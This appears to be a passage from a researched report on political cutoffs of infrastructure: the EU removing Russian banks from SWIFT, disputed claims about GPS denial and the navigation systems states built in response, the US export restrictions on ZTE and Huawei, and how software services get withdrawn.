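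The EU initially let Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank stay on SWIFT because European countries were still buying Russian oil and gas and needed a way to pay for them. It removed Sberbank in June.

The list of banks grew slowly at first, then much faster. The EU's 19th sanctions package placed five more institutions, including Alfa-Bank, under a transaction ban from November 2025, according to BCS Express' *ЕС в рамках санкций запретил транзакции с рядом банков РФ*. Such a ban stops EU companies from dealing with a bank at all and also bars the bank from messaging services. The same package restricted the supply of artificial intelligence and high-performance computing services to Russia. Attack of the Fanboy's *Hungary and Slovakia blocked this EU sanctions package for months* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, gives a total of 70 banks for April 2026. The July package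 imposed a SWIFT ban on 33 Russian banks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU imposes sanctions on 33 Russian banks with SWIFT ban*. The package proposed in November would disconnect another 60, according to UA.News' *The EU Will Disconnect Another 60 Russian Banks from SWIFT* (2026), but it needs the approval of all 27 member states.

| Date | EU measure | Russian banks cut off in total |
|---|---|---|
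| March 2022 | First 7 banks, including VTB | 7 |
| June 2022 | 3 more, including Sberbank | 10 |
| November 2025 | 19th package, 5 more | about 50 |
| April 2026 | 20th package, 20 more | 70 |
| July 2026 | 21st package, 33 more | more than 100 |
| November 2026 | 22nd package, about 60 more | proposed only |

The EU has also frozen the assets of many Russian banks, including 94 banks and other financial institutions in July 2026 and, according to Report's *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals, 101 entities* (2026), nearly 50 more on 16 November. These freezes block funds but do not in themselves remove banks from SWIFT.

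The July list left out Gazprombank and the Russian arm of the Austrian bank Raiffeisen. According to Interfax-Ukraine, EU officials told reporters that some legitimate trade channels had to stay open. As long as a few large banks remain connected, a Russian company whose own bank is cut off can move its foreign payments to one of them. The company then bears the cost and delay of changing banks, which may be far smaller than the loss from having no access at all. The July list suggests that this was happening, because the EU targeted banks that had taken over business from banks already under sanctions. This matches Clayton and colleagues' estimates, in which much of the power comes from controlling the last few percent of a service.

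Shared control also slowed the EU down. It had planned to adopt the 20th sanctions package on 24 February 2026, but Hungary and Slovakia blocked it until 23 April in a dispute over Russian oil deliveries through a pipeline in Ukraine. Both countries still depended on that oil, so Russia's position as a supplier helped delay a cutoff by two months.

### Workarounds and the damage to Russia

Russian banks and their customers also found payment routes through other countries. The EU has responded with transaction bans on foreign banks, which work much like American secondary sanctions. It has listed banks in Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Laos, and its July 2026 package added a Chinese bank, a Mongolian bank and the Indian subsidiaries of Sberbank and VTB. The pressure has led at least one bank, Yelo Bank in Azerbaijan, to disconnect from Russian payment systems, after which the EU lifted its ban.

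Some payments have left the banking system. In 2025 the EU banned transactions in A7A5, a rouble stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value equal to the rouble). Mail.ru's *Банки, энергетика, туризм* also lists sanctions on the token's developer and issuer, and on four banks in Belarus and Kazakhstan for taking part in alternative settlement systems with Russia. It is unclear how much money moves through these routes, because their users have strong reasons to hide it.

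The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) claims that sanctions "have effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system", which is hard to reconcile with the channels the EU has deliberately left open. The Commission's figures do show a large fall in trade. In 2025, EU exports to Russia were 66 percent below their 2021 level, imports from Russia were down 83 percent, and payments for Russian energy were down 85 percent.

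Most of this decline probably has little to do with SWIFT, because the EU also banned many of the goods themselves and set out to replace Russian energy. The figures also exclude Russia's trade with the rest of the world, and its trade with China has grown since 2021. The Russian economy shrank by 0.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but the Commission cites a forecast of 1.3 percent growth for the year. It also reports that Russia has used up more than two-thirds of the liquid assets of its sovereign wealth fund since the war began. The Commission is partly responsible for the sanctions and has an interest in showing that they work, but even it describes an economy under strain rather than in collapse.

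The exclusions partly achieved the allies' aim of February 2022, since the listed banks lost their normal access to foreign payments. The EU's larger aim is to make Russia leave the battlefield and negotiate, but Russia was still fighting more than four years after the invasion. The sanctions may have reduced what Russia could spend on the war. However, nobody can observe how the war would have gone without them, and the effect of the SWIFT exclusions alone is even harder to isolate.

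### SPFS and CIPS

In response to calls in 2014 to disconnect Russia from SWIFT, its central bank built a messaging system called SPFS (System for Transfer of Financial Messages). This was technically easier than it sounds, because anyone can copy SWIFT's public message formats. By 2021 SPFS carried about a fifth of Russia's domestic transfers, and more than 400 banks had joined, most of them from Russia or other former Soviet republics. So when the cutoff came, Russia had a working fallback for domestic payments, much as Northland did in the earlier example.

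SPFS works abroad only if foreign banks are willing to use it. By April 2022 it had users in 52 countries, up from 12, according to Cipriani and colleagues, but the Russian central bank then stopped publishing their names, presumably to protect them from sanctions. In July 2026 the EU banned transactions with a Kyrgyz bank because of the bank's connection with SPFS, according to EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*. Iran's ambassador to Moscow said in 2022 that Iran was working to connect its banks to SPFS, though that link would not give either country access to banks anywhere else.

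China's CIPS (Cross-Border Interbank Payment System) is much larger, and it settles payments in renminbi as well as carrying messages, so it could replace part of what SWIFT does and part of what correspondent banks do. IESE Insight links its creation to the 2012 ban on Iran, while Cipriani and colleagues describe a broader plan to promote the renminbi in trade and finance. CIPS opened in 2015 with 195 participants and had 1,280 by January 2022, including several Russian banks. It processed about 80 trillion yuan ($12.7 trillion) in 2021 and about 175 trillion yuan in 2024.

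These totals overstate how independent CIPS is. Cipriani and colleagues put its payment volume at about 0.3 percent of SWIFT's in the early 2020s. They also note that most CIPS transactions still used SWIFT messages, because many participants had no separate CIPS terminal. A bank cut off from SWIFT would need its partners to install one before it could reach them through CIPS alone. Chinese banks have also been wary of SPFS, Russia's system, and only one had joined when they wrote. A Chinese bank that needs its account in New York can lose it for handling a forbidden Russian payment, whichever network carried the message.

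## Was India denied GPS in 1999, and why did states build their own navigation satellites?

Russia and China have struggled to replace SWIFT because a payment network is useful only if banks abroad join it too. Satellite navigation doesn't have this problem, and Russia, China, the European Union and India have all built alternatives to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). There is only weak evidence that Washington used GPS against China during a crisis over Taiwan in 1996 or against India during a war with Pakistan in 1999, though many accounts give these incidents as the reason the two countries built their own systems.

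### A one-way broadcast

Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The clock in a phone is too crude for this, because an error of one millisecond puts every distance out by 300 kilometres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as another unknown. For satellite i, it solves

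ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. A receiver fixed to a telephone mast already knows its position, so it has only b left to find and can keep accurate time with one satellite.

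A GPS receiver picks up signals but does not transmit any. The operator has no list of users and learns nothing about them, so GPS has no panopticon effect. Its chokepoint effect is also hard to target. SWIFT can disconnect one named bank, but an open GPS signal reaches everyone within view of the satellite, and each satellite is in view of more than a third of the Earth's surface.

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal by adding small errors, mainly in the timing, under a policy called Selective Availability. A timing error of 300 billionths of a second shifts the measured distance to a satellite by 90 metres. Civilian positions were accurate to within about 100 metres 95 percent of the time. After President Clinton ended the policy, typical errors fell to between 10 and 20 metres, and a modern phone under an open sky is usually accurate to about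 5 metres. The newest GPS satellites can't apply Selective Availability.

The policy hurt Americans as well as foreigners. In the 1991 Gulf War the US military had too few of its own receivers and relied partly on civilian ones, so the government temporarily stopped degrading the signal. Users also got around the added errors by placing a fixed receiver at a precisely surveyed point, where it could measure the error in the signal and transmit a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard set up such a service for ships while the Air Force was still adding the errors.

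The United States can be more selective with its encrypted military signals, because only receivers with the right keys can use them and Washington decides which countries get the keys. A country without the keys can still use the open signal.

The United States can also jam the open signal in one region. GPS signals reach the ground so faint that a modest transmitter can drown them out, at least for receivers in its line of sight. The White House announced in 2000 that it had demonstrated the ability to deny GPS regionally. Other countries can do this too, and governments around the Baltic Sea blame Russia for repeated interference with aircraft navigation there. CAPS (2021), an Indian think tank on air power, writes that the United States reserves the right to degrade GPS for non-allied users and to deny it to entire regions. Selective Availability, however, never distinguished between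 allies and other users, since it affected everyone without the keys.

### What did India ask for in 1999?

Between May and July 1999, Indian forces fought to drive Pakistani troops from the heights around Kargil, in Kashmir. *Kargil war mother of GPS* (2014), a post on the blog Brown Pundits, gives the usual version of the story, in which the Indian military sought "GPS data for the region" and the US government refused to supply it. The passage names no officials and gives no date for the request. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces the claim to a Times of India article of 5 April 2014 and qualifies it with "reportedly". Older versions of the claim may exist, but that article appeared almost fifteen years after the war, the day after India launched its second navigation satellite.

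Specialists cite no official confirmation that India was denied GPS in 1999. Lele (2016), answering a reader's question for the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in Delhi, wrote that open sources contained no official information about a denial, only a few media references. Gopalaswamy (2020), in *Why India Decided To Develop Its Own ‘GPS’, The NavIC*, repeats the story but notes that there is "no official record" of it. Even so, Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026) states as fact, without giving a source, that access was restricted over the combat zone.

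The phrase "GPS data for the region" is odd, because nobody has to request the open signal. India was evidently receiving it. Early Times, an Indian newspaper, reports that fighter pilots flew missions over Kargil with hand-held GPS sets, though it also repeats the claim that the US refused India's request. Chauhan (2024) interviewed Narayan Menon, the retired air vice marshal who was in command in Jammu and Kashmir during the war, and the article's headline, *'GPS fixed in fighter aircraft for 1st time in Kargil war'*, is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of GPS. A shutdown from space would also have affected Pakistan and much of Asia.

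The United States may have refused a narrower request, for access to the encrypted military signal, which was much more accurate than the degraded civilian one. In steep mountains, an error of 100 metres can put a bomb on the wrong side of a ridge. The United States had imposed sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in 1998, so a refusal to share military technology a year later would not be surprising. India could have corrected much of the civilian error with its own ground stations, but it would have had to set them up and get the corrections to its pilots during a war.

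India may also have asked for satellite images rather than GPS. C3S, an Indian research centre, claims that the requested data would have revealed Pakistani troops and their movements. Satellite images could have done that, but a GPS signal only lets a receiver calculate its own position. Later writers may therefore have confused a request for imagery with a request for GPS.

The record therefore supports only part of the story. India used GPS in the war, and the United States degraded the civilian signal everywhere and controlled access to the accurate military service. No public document shows that India requested that service or that Washington refused it.

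### Did China lose two missiles because of GPS?

In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate the island. Thirteen years later, a retired senior military official told the South China Morning Post that the first missile hit its target, but "we lost track of the second and the third", and he blamed the United States. According to the article, Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, he was the first to say that Washington had actually denied China access to GPS in 1996.

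The story depends on this one unnamed officer. The article also wrongly links the crisis to a proposal by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, for "state-to-state" relations. Lee made that proposal in 1999, whereas the missile tests followed his visit to the United States in June 1995.

The technical explanation is possible but incomplete. China fired DF-15 missiles, which steer mainly with onboard sensors that measure acceleration and need no outside signal. If the missiles also used GPS, Selective Availability could have added an error of about 100 metres, but it wouldn't have made them disappear. Jamming could have disrupted a GPS device used to track them, and so could an ordinary export restriction, because manufacturers built many civilian receivers to stop working at the speeds and altitudes a ballistic missile reaches. No public evidence settles which of these happened, if any did.

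Later accounts made the claim sound firmer. RNT Foundation's *GPS & China’s “Unforgettable Humiliation”* attributes it to China, rather than to one retired officer, and describes the humiliation as the origin of China's BeiDou navigation system. The foundation campaigns for alternatives to GPS, so the story suits its cause. South China Morning Post's *Was China’s military modernisation driven by its ‘humiliation’ in 1996?* says only that interference "is thought to be" the reason for the loss. At most, the 1996 episode made work on BeiDou more urgent. It can't have started the programme, because a Chinese engineer proposed satellite navigation in 1983 and the government approved the programme in 1994.

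### Four more systems

The costs in this table are rough and cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| System | Approved | First satellite | Service | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | 1976 | 1982 | Full constellation in 1995 and again in 2011 | A third of Russia's space budget in 2010 |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | 2000 | Asia-Pacific in 2012, global in 2020 | $10 billion, according to press estimates |
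| Galileo (EU) | 2002 | 2005, a test satellite | First services in 2016 | €10 billion |
| NavIC (India) | 2006 | 2013 | Regional in 2018 | $528 million by 2014 |

GLONASS does not fit well with CAPS's claim that all the foreign systems arose from the need for uninterrupted navigation signals. The Soviet government approved it two years before the first GPS satellite reached orbit, so it had never depended on GPS. It wanted to match the United States with a military system for its own ships, submarines and missiles.

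GLONASS also shows that a state has to keep paying for its independence. The early satellites lasted only a few years, and Russia could not afford to replace them in the late 1990s. The constellation shrank from 24 working satellites to fewer than ten before the government rebuilt it. Russia has since kept roughly 24 in service, but many are old, and Western sanctions have made it harder to buy electronic parts for new ones.

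China's stated motive fits the fear of denial better. Chan reports that Chinese military officials had said several times that Washington could deny them GPS. Unlike GPS, the first version of BeiDou required users to send a signal to a control centre, which calculated their position, so the system revealed where every user was. Later versions added a one-way service like GPS, and the third generation, with 30 satellites, now covers the whole world.

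### Washington objects to Galileo

The European case is the clearest evidence that a dependent state may build an alternative without first suffering a cutoff. Most EU members were NATO allies of the United States, which had never cut them off from GPS. But European governments had no say in how the US military ran the system, and they wanted a share of the industry that satellite navigation was creating. French President Jacques Chirac warned in 2001 that Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States if it gave up such technologies.

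The US government tried to discourage Galileo. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers about the project's military implications. A few months later the State Department said it saw "no compelling need" for the project, because GPS would meet the world's needs.

The main technical dispute was over radio frequencies. Europe planned to put Galileo's encrypted government signal on frequencies that the United States intended to use for a new military signal. In a war, American commanders wanted to be able to jam every other navigation signal in an area while their own forces kept using GPS. If the signals overlapped, jamming Galileo would also jam the signal their own troops relied on. Washington therefore objected partly to preserve its ability to deny satellite navigation to others, the same ability that worried Europe. The two sides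 agreed in 2004 to separate the signals.

Galileo then took much longer to build than planned. A scheme to share the cost with private companies collapsed in 2007, and the EU had to pay for the satellites itself. In 2014 a rocket put two of them into the wrong orbits. Galileo now provides worldwide coverage, and many phones use it.

Galileo has also given the EU a chokepoint. After Britain voted for Brexit, the EU barred British firms from sensitive work on Galileo's encrypted service, although Britain had helped to pay for the system. The British government spent about £90 million studying a replacement before it dropped the plan in 2020. British users kept access to Galileo's open signal, which anyone can use. This case is much better documented than the refusal at Kargil, and it happened between close partners.

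### India looks for a partner, then builds alone

According to Gopalaswamy, India first tried to join other countries' systems. It offered to contribute to Galileo in return for data accurate enough for military use, but the talks failed over India's concerns about who else would get the data and about Chinese funding. Russia then offered GLONASS data accurate enough for military use but withheld the codes needed for precision missiles. A second foreign supplier would have given India a better fallback if it lost access to GPS, but not everything it wanted.

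The Indian government approved NavIC (Navigation with Indian Constellation), originally called the Indian Regional Navigation Satellite System, in May 2006. If the Kargil war prompted the decision, it took seven years. There is better evidence that India feared being denied GPS than that it was denied. C3S quotes S. Ramakrishnan, the director of a major Indian space centre, who called the withdrawal of a service during a conflict "a way of arm twisting" and said a country should protect itself against it.

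India kept the project affordable by covering only its own territory and a zone of about 1,500 kilometres around it. That required seven satellites, compared with at least 24 for a global system. The cost still rose from 14.2 billion rupees at approval to 32.6 billion by 2014, according to the Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network*.

All three atomic clocks on the first satellite had failed by early 2017. India launched a replacement that August, but the rocket failed to deliver it. By March 2026, clocks had failed on six satellites, according to a list compiled by RNA Media. The latest was IRNSS-1F, whose clock stopped on 13 March (The Space Review). The satellite had just completed its planned ten years in orbit, according to the space agency's statement in GPS World (2026). Another satellite, NVS-02, reached space in January 2025, but a propulsion fault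 kept it from reaching its intended orbit.

Of the eleven satellites India had launched, six had failed clocks and two had never reached the right orbit, which left three in working order. A minister told parliament in July 2026 that NavIC could no longer provide positions on its own, because that takes four satellites. Its timing service still worked, as expected from the equation above.

India launched its twelfth navigation satellite, NVS-03, on 30 October 2026. ABP Live's *ISRO Successfully Launches NVS-03 Satellite, Restores NavIC To Minimum Operational Configuration* reports that engineers opened its propulsion valves before launch as a precaution. The head of the space agency announced that the constellation was back to four satellites, but Financial Express' *How ISRO’s NVS-03 satellite launch could improve navigation on smartphones* (2026) reported that the new one still had to reach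 its final orbit. Losing any one of the four would end independent positioning again.

A Swiss manufacturer had supplied some of the clocks that failed. India no longer had to rely on a foreign service, but its own system still depended on foreign parts. Imported parts are safer than an imported service in a political dispute, though they may not work. India has since developed its own rubidium clock.

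### Why the duplication worked

The Indian government told parliament that the gap in NavIC created no security weakness for its users, because their receivers also used GPS, Galileo and GLONASS. The government has an interest in saying so, and until NVS-03 enters service, India's armed forces need foreign satellites to find their position. But they don't depend on any single foreign government. A modern phone under an open sky can often receive signals from thirty or more navigation satellites, perhaps ten of them GPS. If the GPS signals stopped, the phone could still find its position with little loss of accuracy.

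This has greatly reduced what Washington could gain by threatening to withdraw the open signal. The threat was never very credible, since carrying it out worldwide would also hurt American civilians. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the US economy about $1 billion a day. Washington still has some leverage over users whose equipment works only with GPS and over allied forces that need the encrypted signal. Jamming also remains a danger. The systems broadcast on the same or neighbouring frequencies so that one cheap receiver can use them all, which means a jammer aimed at GPS can disrupt several systems at once.

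Satellite navigation was unusually easy to duplicate in this way. A Galileo receiver works just as well if nobody else owns one. Users also didn't have to abandon GPS to try an alternative, since manufacturers could add other systems to the same chip. Serving more receivers costs the operator nothing extra, so a newcomer can offer its signal free worldwide.

The builders also knew that the project could succeed. GPS had demonstrated the method, and the US government had published the format of its civilian signals. The remaining engineering was expensive, especially for clocks and rockets, and China still took 26 years to get from approval to global coverage. The accuracy that users needed hardly changed in that time. A driver who needs a position accurate to five metres gains little from a system accurate to one, so a latecomer could catch up by reaching a fixed standard. That would not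 be enough to catch up with a service that kept becoming more useful as it improved, as advanced AI might.

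## What did losing Android services and American chips do to Huawei?

A company that loses access to phone chips and app stores has to match products that improve every year. The US government put two Chinese telecoms companies in that position. ZTE, the smaller one, stopped most of its business within weeks in 2018 and then accepted American terms. Huawei came under restrictions in 2019. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021 but had nearly returned to its earlier peak by 2025.

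### ZTE halts in 24 days

In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $892 million in penalties for supplying American equipment to Iran and North Korea in breach of US sanctions. The settlement included a seven-year denial order barring ZTE from receiving American exports, which the government suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms. The government activated the order on 15 April 2018. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees responsible, but had paid them bonuses instead. The order took effect on a Sunday and gave American suppliers no time to wind down their business, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018).

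American companies supplied only an estimated 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's components, according to JD Supra. But ZTE bought its processors from Qualcomm, an American company, and could not make working phones without them. On 9 May, less than a month after the cutoff, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (*Inside Information Announcement*, 2018). Fortune (2018) reported that its inventory had run out.

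Four days later President Trump tweeted that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, because the ban was costing too many Chinese jobs. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its whole board and senior leadership, and accepted, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the ban in July but kept a new suspended order in place for ten years.

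ZTE lost 6.98 billion yuan in 2018, after a profit of 4.57 billion the year before. The $1 billion penalty accounts for more than half of that swing, so revenue is a better measure of the interruption's effect. Revenue fell by 21.4 percent, according to *Despite a $1 billion loss ZTE is seeing light*. Caixin Global's *Clash With Washington Drove ZTE $1 Billion Into the Red Last Year* (2019) reports that ZTE also ended the year with about 6,500 fewer employees.

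ZTE had known since 2017 that the order could return, so it presumably misjudged either its chance of being caught or the US government's willingness to act. Once the ban was in force, ZTE quickly made large concessions because it had almost no alternative and the government was offering a clear way out.

### Huawei joins the Entity List

Huawei's way out was much less clear. On 16 May 2019 the US government put it and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, a register of organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the requirement covered everything subject to American export rules, and officials would normally refuse a licence. The bureau, which runs US export controls, cited an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran. Huawei denied the charges.

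The rule specified no fine or reform that would get Huawei removed from the list. A committee of officials can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The compliance condition implies that Huawei had little reason to offer concessions, because it could not expect them to restore its supplies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) temporarily eased the restrictions with a general licence that let suppliers keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones. It renewed the licence several times until August 2020. An immediate halt would also have hurt some small American telephone companies that used Huawei equipment.

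### What Google could withdraw

Android phones combine the Android Open Source Project, a basic operating system that anyone may copy and modify for free, with Google Mobile Services, which adds Google's own apps, including the Play Store, Maps, Gmail and YouTube. Phone makers need a licence from Google to install these apps. Huawei could still use the open-source system but lost Google Mobile Services on new models, much as a country could keep running an open-weight AI model after losing access to a provider's service.

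The licensed layer includes background software that other companies' apps rely on. A taxi app, for example, may use it to draw a map, find the passenger and send a notification when the car arrives. Google lists all three functions among the tools it gives developers. Even if a Huawei owner got the taxi app from another store, parts of it could fail. Gizmodo (2020) reported that Google also warned that its own apps would not work reliably if people installed them unofficially on new Huawei phones. Phones already on sale by 16 May 2019 kept their apps and updates.

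Huawei offered a substitute, Huawei Mobile Services, but developers had to adapt their apps to it. Suppose adapting an app costs €50,000, each user brings in €1, and one phone owner in twenty uses the app. The developer recovers the cost only if at least a million people in that market own the new Huawei phones. If sales fall below that, developers stop adapting their apps, which makes the phones even harder to sell.

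Losing Google's apps did Huawei little harm in China, where the authorities already blocked most of them and local companies such as Tencent and Baidu supplied alternatives. In Europe, Huawei's second-largest market, the apps were critical to staying competitive, according to an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Google suspends some business with Huawei after Trump blacklist* (2019). Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, puts Huawei's share of new smartphones in the country at between 5 and 10 percent at its peak and no more than 1 percent in 2021 (*Appendix B Market outcomes*). The regulator links the decline to Huawei's switch to its own services, although by 2021 Huawei was also short of chips.

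### How American rules reached a factory in Taiwan

Huawei designed its best phone chips through a subsidiary called HiSilicon, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them. The 2019 listing did not stop TSMC, because American export rules covered most foreign-made goods sent to China only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of their value. A $50 chip with $5 of such content was not covered. American companies also used this threshold, and the memory-chip maker Micron resumed some shipments to Huawei within weeks of the listing.

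Washington closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made product based on the technology or tools used to make it, regardless of its share of American content. In May 2020 Washington began requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with certain American equipment or software. Huawei could still have bought another company's standard chips, so in August Washington extended the rule to almost any chip made with such tools if Huawei was a party to the sale.

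Every advanced chip factory used American machines, and chip designers relied heavily on American software. Defying the rule would have put TSMC's supply of equipment and its business with American customers at risk, so it stopped deliveries to Huawei in mid-September 2020. Farrell and Newman's first condition for coercion is jurisdiction over a hub. The United States had no territorial authority over TSMC's factories, but it had jurisdiction over suppliers that TSMC could not replace.

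Losing Google's services made Huawei's phones less attractive abroad. The chip rules limited how many phones it could build for any market, including China. Huawei used up its stockpile of chips and later received more from Qualcomm under an American licence, but only versions that could not connect to 5G.

### The fall and the recovery in figures

The phone figures in this table are analysts' estimates, rounded. They include Huawei's cheaper brand, Honor, until late 2020, and from 2023 they cover only China.

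| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Phones shipped (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 206 |
| 2019 | 859 | 240 |
| 2020 | 891 | 189 |
| 2021 | 637 | 35 |
| 2022 | 642 | 30 |
| 2023 | 704 | 32 (China) |
| 2024 | 862 | 48 (China) |
| 2025 | 881 | 47 (China) |

Huawei shipped more phones in 2019 than in 2018, even though it lost Google's services partway through the year. By some counts it was the world's largest phone maker in the second quarter of 2020, helped by loyal Chinese buyers and a pandemic that was then hurting its rivals' main markets more than China. In 2021, after chip deliveries had stopped, its revenue from consumer products fell by half, while its revenue from telephone networks fell by only 7 percent. This timing is the best evidence that the chip rules did more damage than the loss of Google.

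Some of the fall in shipments reflects Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand in November 2020. Honor had been shipping about 70 million phones a year, equal to roughly a third of the 205 million drop in Huawei's annual shipments between 2019 and 2021. Huawei sold the brand to a group of its dealers and a company backed by the city of Shenzhen so that Honor could buy the parts that Huawei could not. As a separate company, Honor regained access to Google's services and Qualcomm's chips. The sale also helped raise Huawei's 2021 profit to a record 114 billion yuan, so profit is a poor measure of the damage that year.

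Huawei's revenue grew by 2.2 percent in 2025 to its second-highest level ever, according to Zhang (2026) in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*. That was 1 percent below its 2020 revenue. If Huawei had matched its 2020 revenue in each of the next five years, it would have taken in about 731 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more than it did. Part of that difference was revenue from Honor, which Huawei sold and was paid for. But the comparison also assumes no growth, and Huawei had grown by 19 percent in 2019.

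### Replacing Android, then the chips

Huawei had been preparing an alternative to Android for several years when the restrictions began. It announced HarmonyOS in August 2019 and brought it to phones in 2021. At first HarmonyOS could run Android apps, so customers did not have to wait for developers to write new ones. Huawei dropped this support in a version it released in China in late 2024. Phones outside China kept a system based on open-source Android, according to *Huawei will keep Android app support for international devices*.

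Huawei reported that by the end of 2025 more than 36 million devices ran the two newest versions of HarmonyOS and its store offered more than 350,000 apps and services (TechNode, *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report*, 2026). Huawei shipped about 47 million phones in China that year, so many of its customers were evidently still using older versions. By comparison, Google counted about 2.5 billion active Android devices in 2019. HarmonyOS has replaced Android for a growing number of Chinese users, but it has not restored Huawei's position in Europe.

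The chips were harder to replace. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers label generations of manufacturing that fit more transistors on the same area. TSMC had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips since 2018 and had made Huawei's 2020 phone chip on a 5-nanometre process.

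SMIC reached this level without the machines that TSMC uses to print patterns on its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. SMIC instead repeated steps on older ASML machines, which is slower and tends to ruin more chips. It also used American equipment, so the Chinese-made chip still depended on foreign tools, as India's navigation satellites depended on Swiss clocks.

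Huawei also designs AI processors called Ascend, and in 2025 it introduced a system that links 384 of them. Each chip had about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's best chip at the time, but the whole system had about two-thirds more than a standard 72-chip Nvidia system. It also used roughly four times as much electricity, so it could compete where electricity was plentiful and buyers could not get Nvidia's best products. Several developers of Chinese open-weight models have adapted their models to run on Ascend chips.

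### A stronger competitor with weaker chips

In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called American chip controls a failure and argued that they had spurred Chinese rivals. He had an interest in saying so, because Nvidia had lost Chinese sales to the controls, but Huawei's record gives his argument some support. Fortune (2025) described the company as thriving and said it had adapted to the sanctions. Huawei (2026) reports spending 192 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8 percent of its revenue. The controls also brought customers to Huawei and SMIC. Before 2019, Chinese phone makers had little reason to choose SMIC over TSMC, which was better, and Chinese cloud companies had little reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips when they could get Nvidia's. Once the better suppliers were unavailable or unreliable, Huawei and SMIC could sell inferior products and use the income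 to improve them.

It is harder to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Huawei founded HiSilicon in 2004, and the Chinese government set ambitious targets for domestic chipmaking in 2015. The US government probably sped up an existing effort and united Chinese companies behind it. China has since also used its control of critical minerals to retaliate.

The evidence for a lasting lag is strongest in manufacturing. SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chip appeared about five years after TSMC's first ones. According to TechInsights, SMIC used a more advanced process for Huawei's late-2025 phone chip, but that process still packed transistors less densely than the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung had in 2020. By late 2025, TSMC was starting to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips.

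Huawei also had trouble making enough AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year. He had an interest in a low figure, and some outside estimates were several times higher. Those estimates partly reflected chips that TSMC had made for an intermediary and that reached Huawei despite the rules. Even the higher estimates were far below Nvidia's output.

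Both views can be true, because one is about Huawei's independence and the other is about its technical level. Washington kept Huawei years behind in chips but lost much of its ability to threaten the company again. In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. Huawei's revenue still grew by 22 percent that year.

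## Can everyday software, cloud and satellite services be cut off for political reasons?

Since 2019, governments and companies have withdrawn software, cloud and satellite services for political reasons from users including a refinery, an army and a prosecutor. Huawei could draw on a stockpile of chips while it looked for replacements, but users can't stockpile services such as email. Several of these cutoffs ended within days, and the longest-lasting ones affected individuals.

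### How a provider withdraws a service

An online provider checks a directory of accounts whenever somebody signs in, so an administrator can suspend a user by marking the account as disabled. Any open session ends when its temporary pass expires, often within about an hour. The user's files stay on the servers, but the user can no longer reach them. An organisation that buys email for its staff also has administrators who can disable accounts, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the provider or the customer suspended someone.

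Programs on the user's own computer take longer to fail. Many subscription programs periodically check that the licence is valid and stop working if the check fails. The user keeps the files but may have no program that can open them. A program that never checks will keep running, but the provider can withhold updates. Unfixed security flaws then accumulate, and attackers can identify them by studying the updates that other customers receive.

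Websites also depend on credentials that others issue, such as the domain name that directs visitors to the site. In August 2026 the US State Department listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian web-hosting collective, as a terrorist organisation, though Italy had not. According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, the collective lost its domain, its PayPal account and an Italian bank account, and announced within days that it was closing.

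A provider can also block a whole area. Websites usually guess a visitor's country from their internet address, which the visitor can disguise by sending traffic through a computer in another country. Blocks on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, are harder to evade because its terminals work out their own location and the network can refuse service in blocked areas. The mildest method is to stop new sales, as Microsoft did in Russia in March 2022 (Microsoft 2023).

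| Case | Who decided | Demand | Duration | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe, citing a US order | None on users | Cancelled after three weeks' notice | Wait for a US licence |
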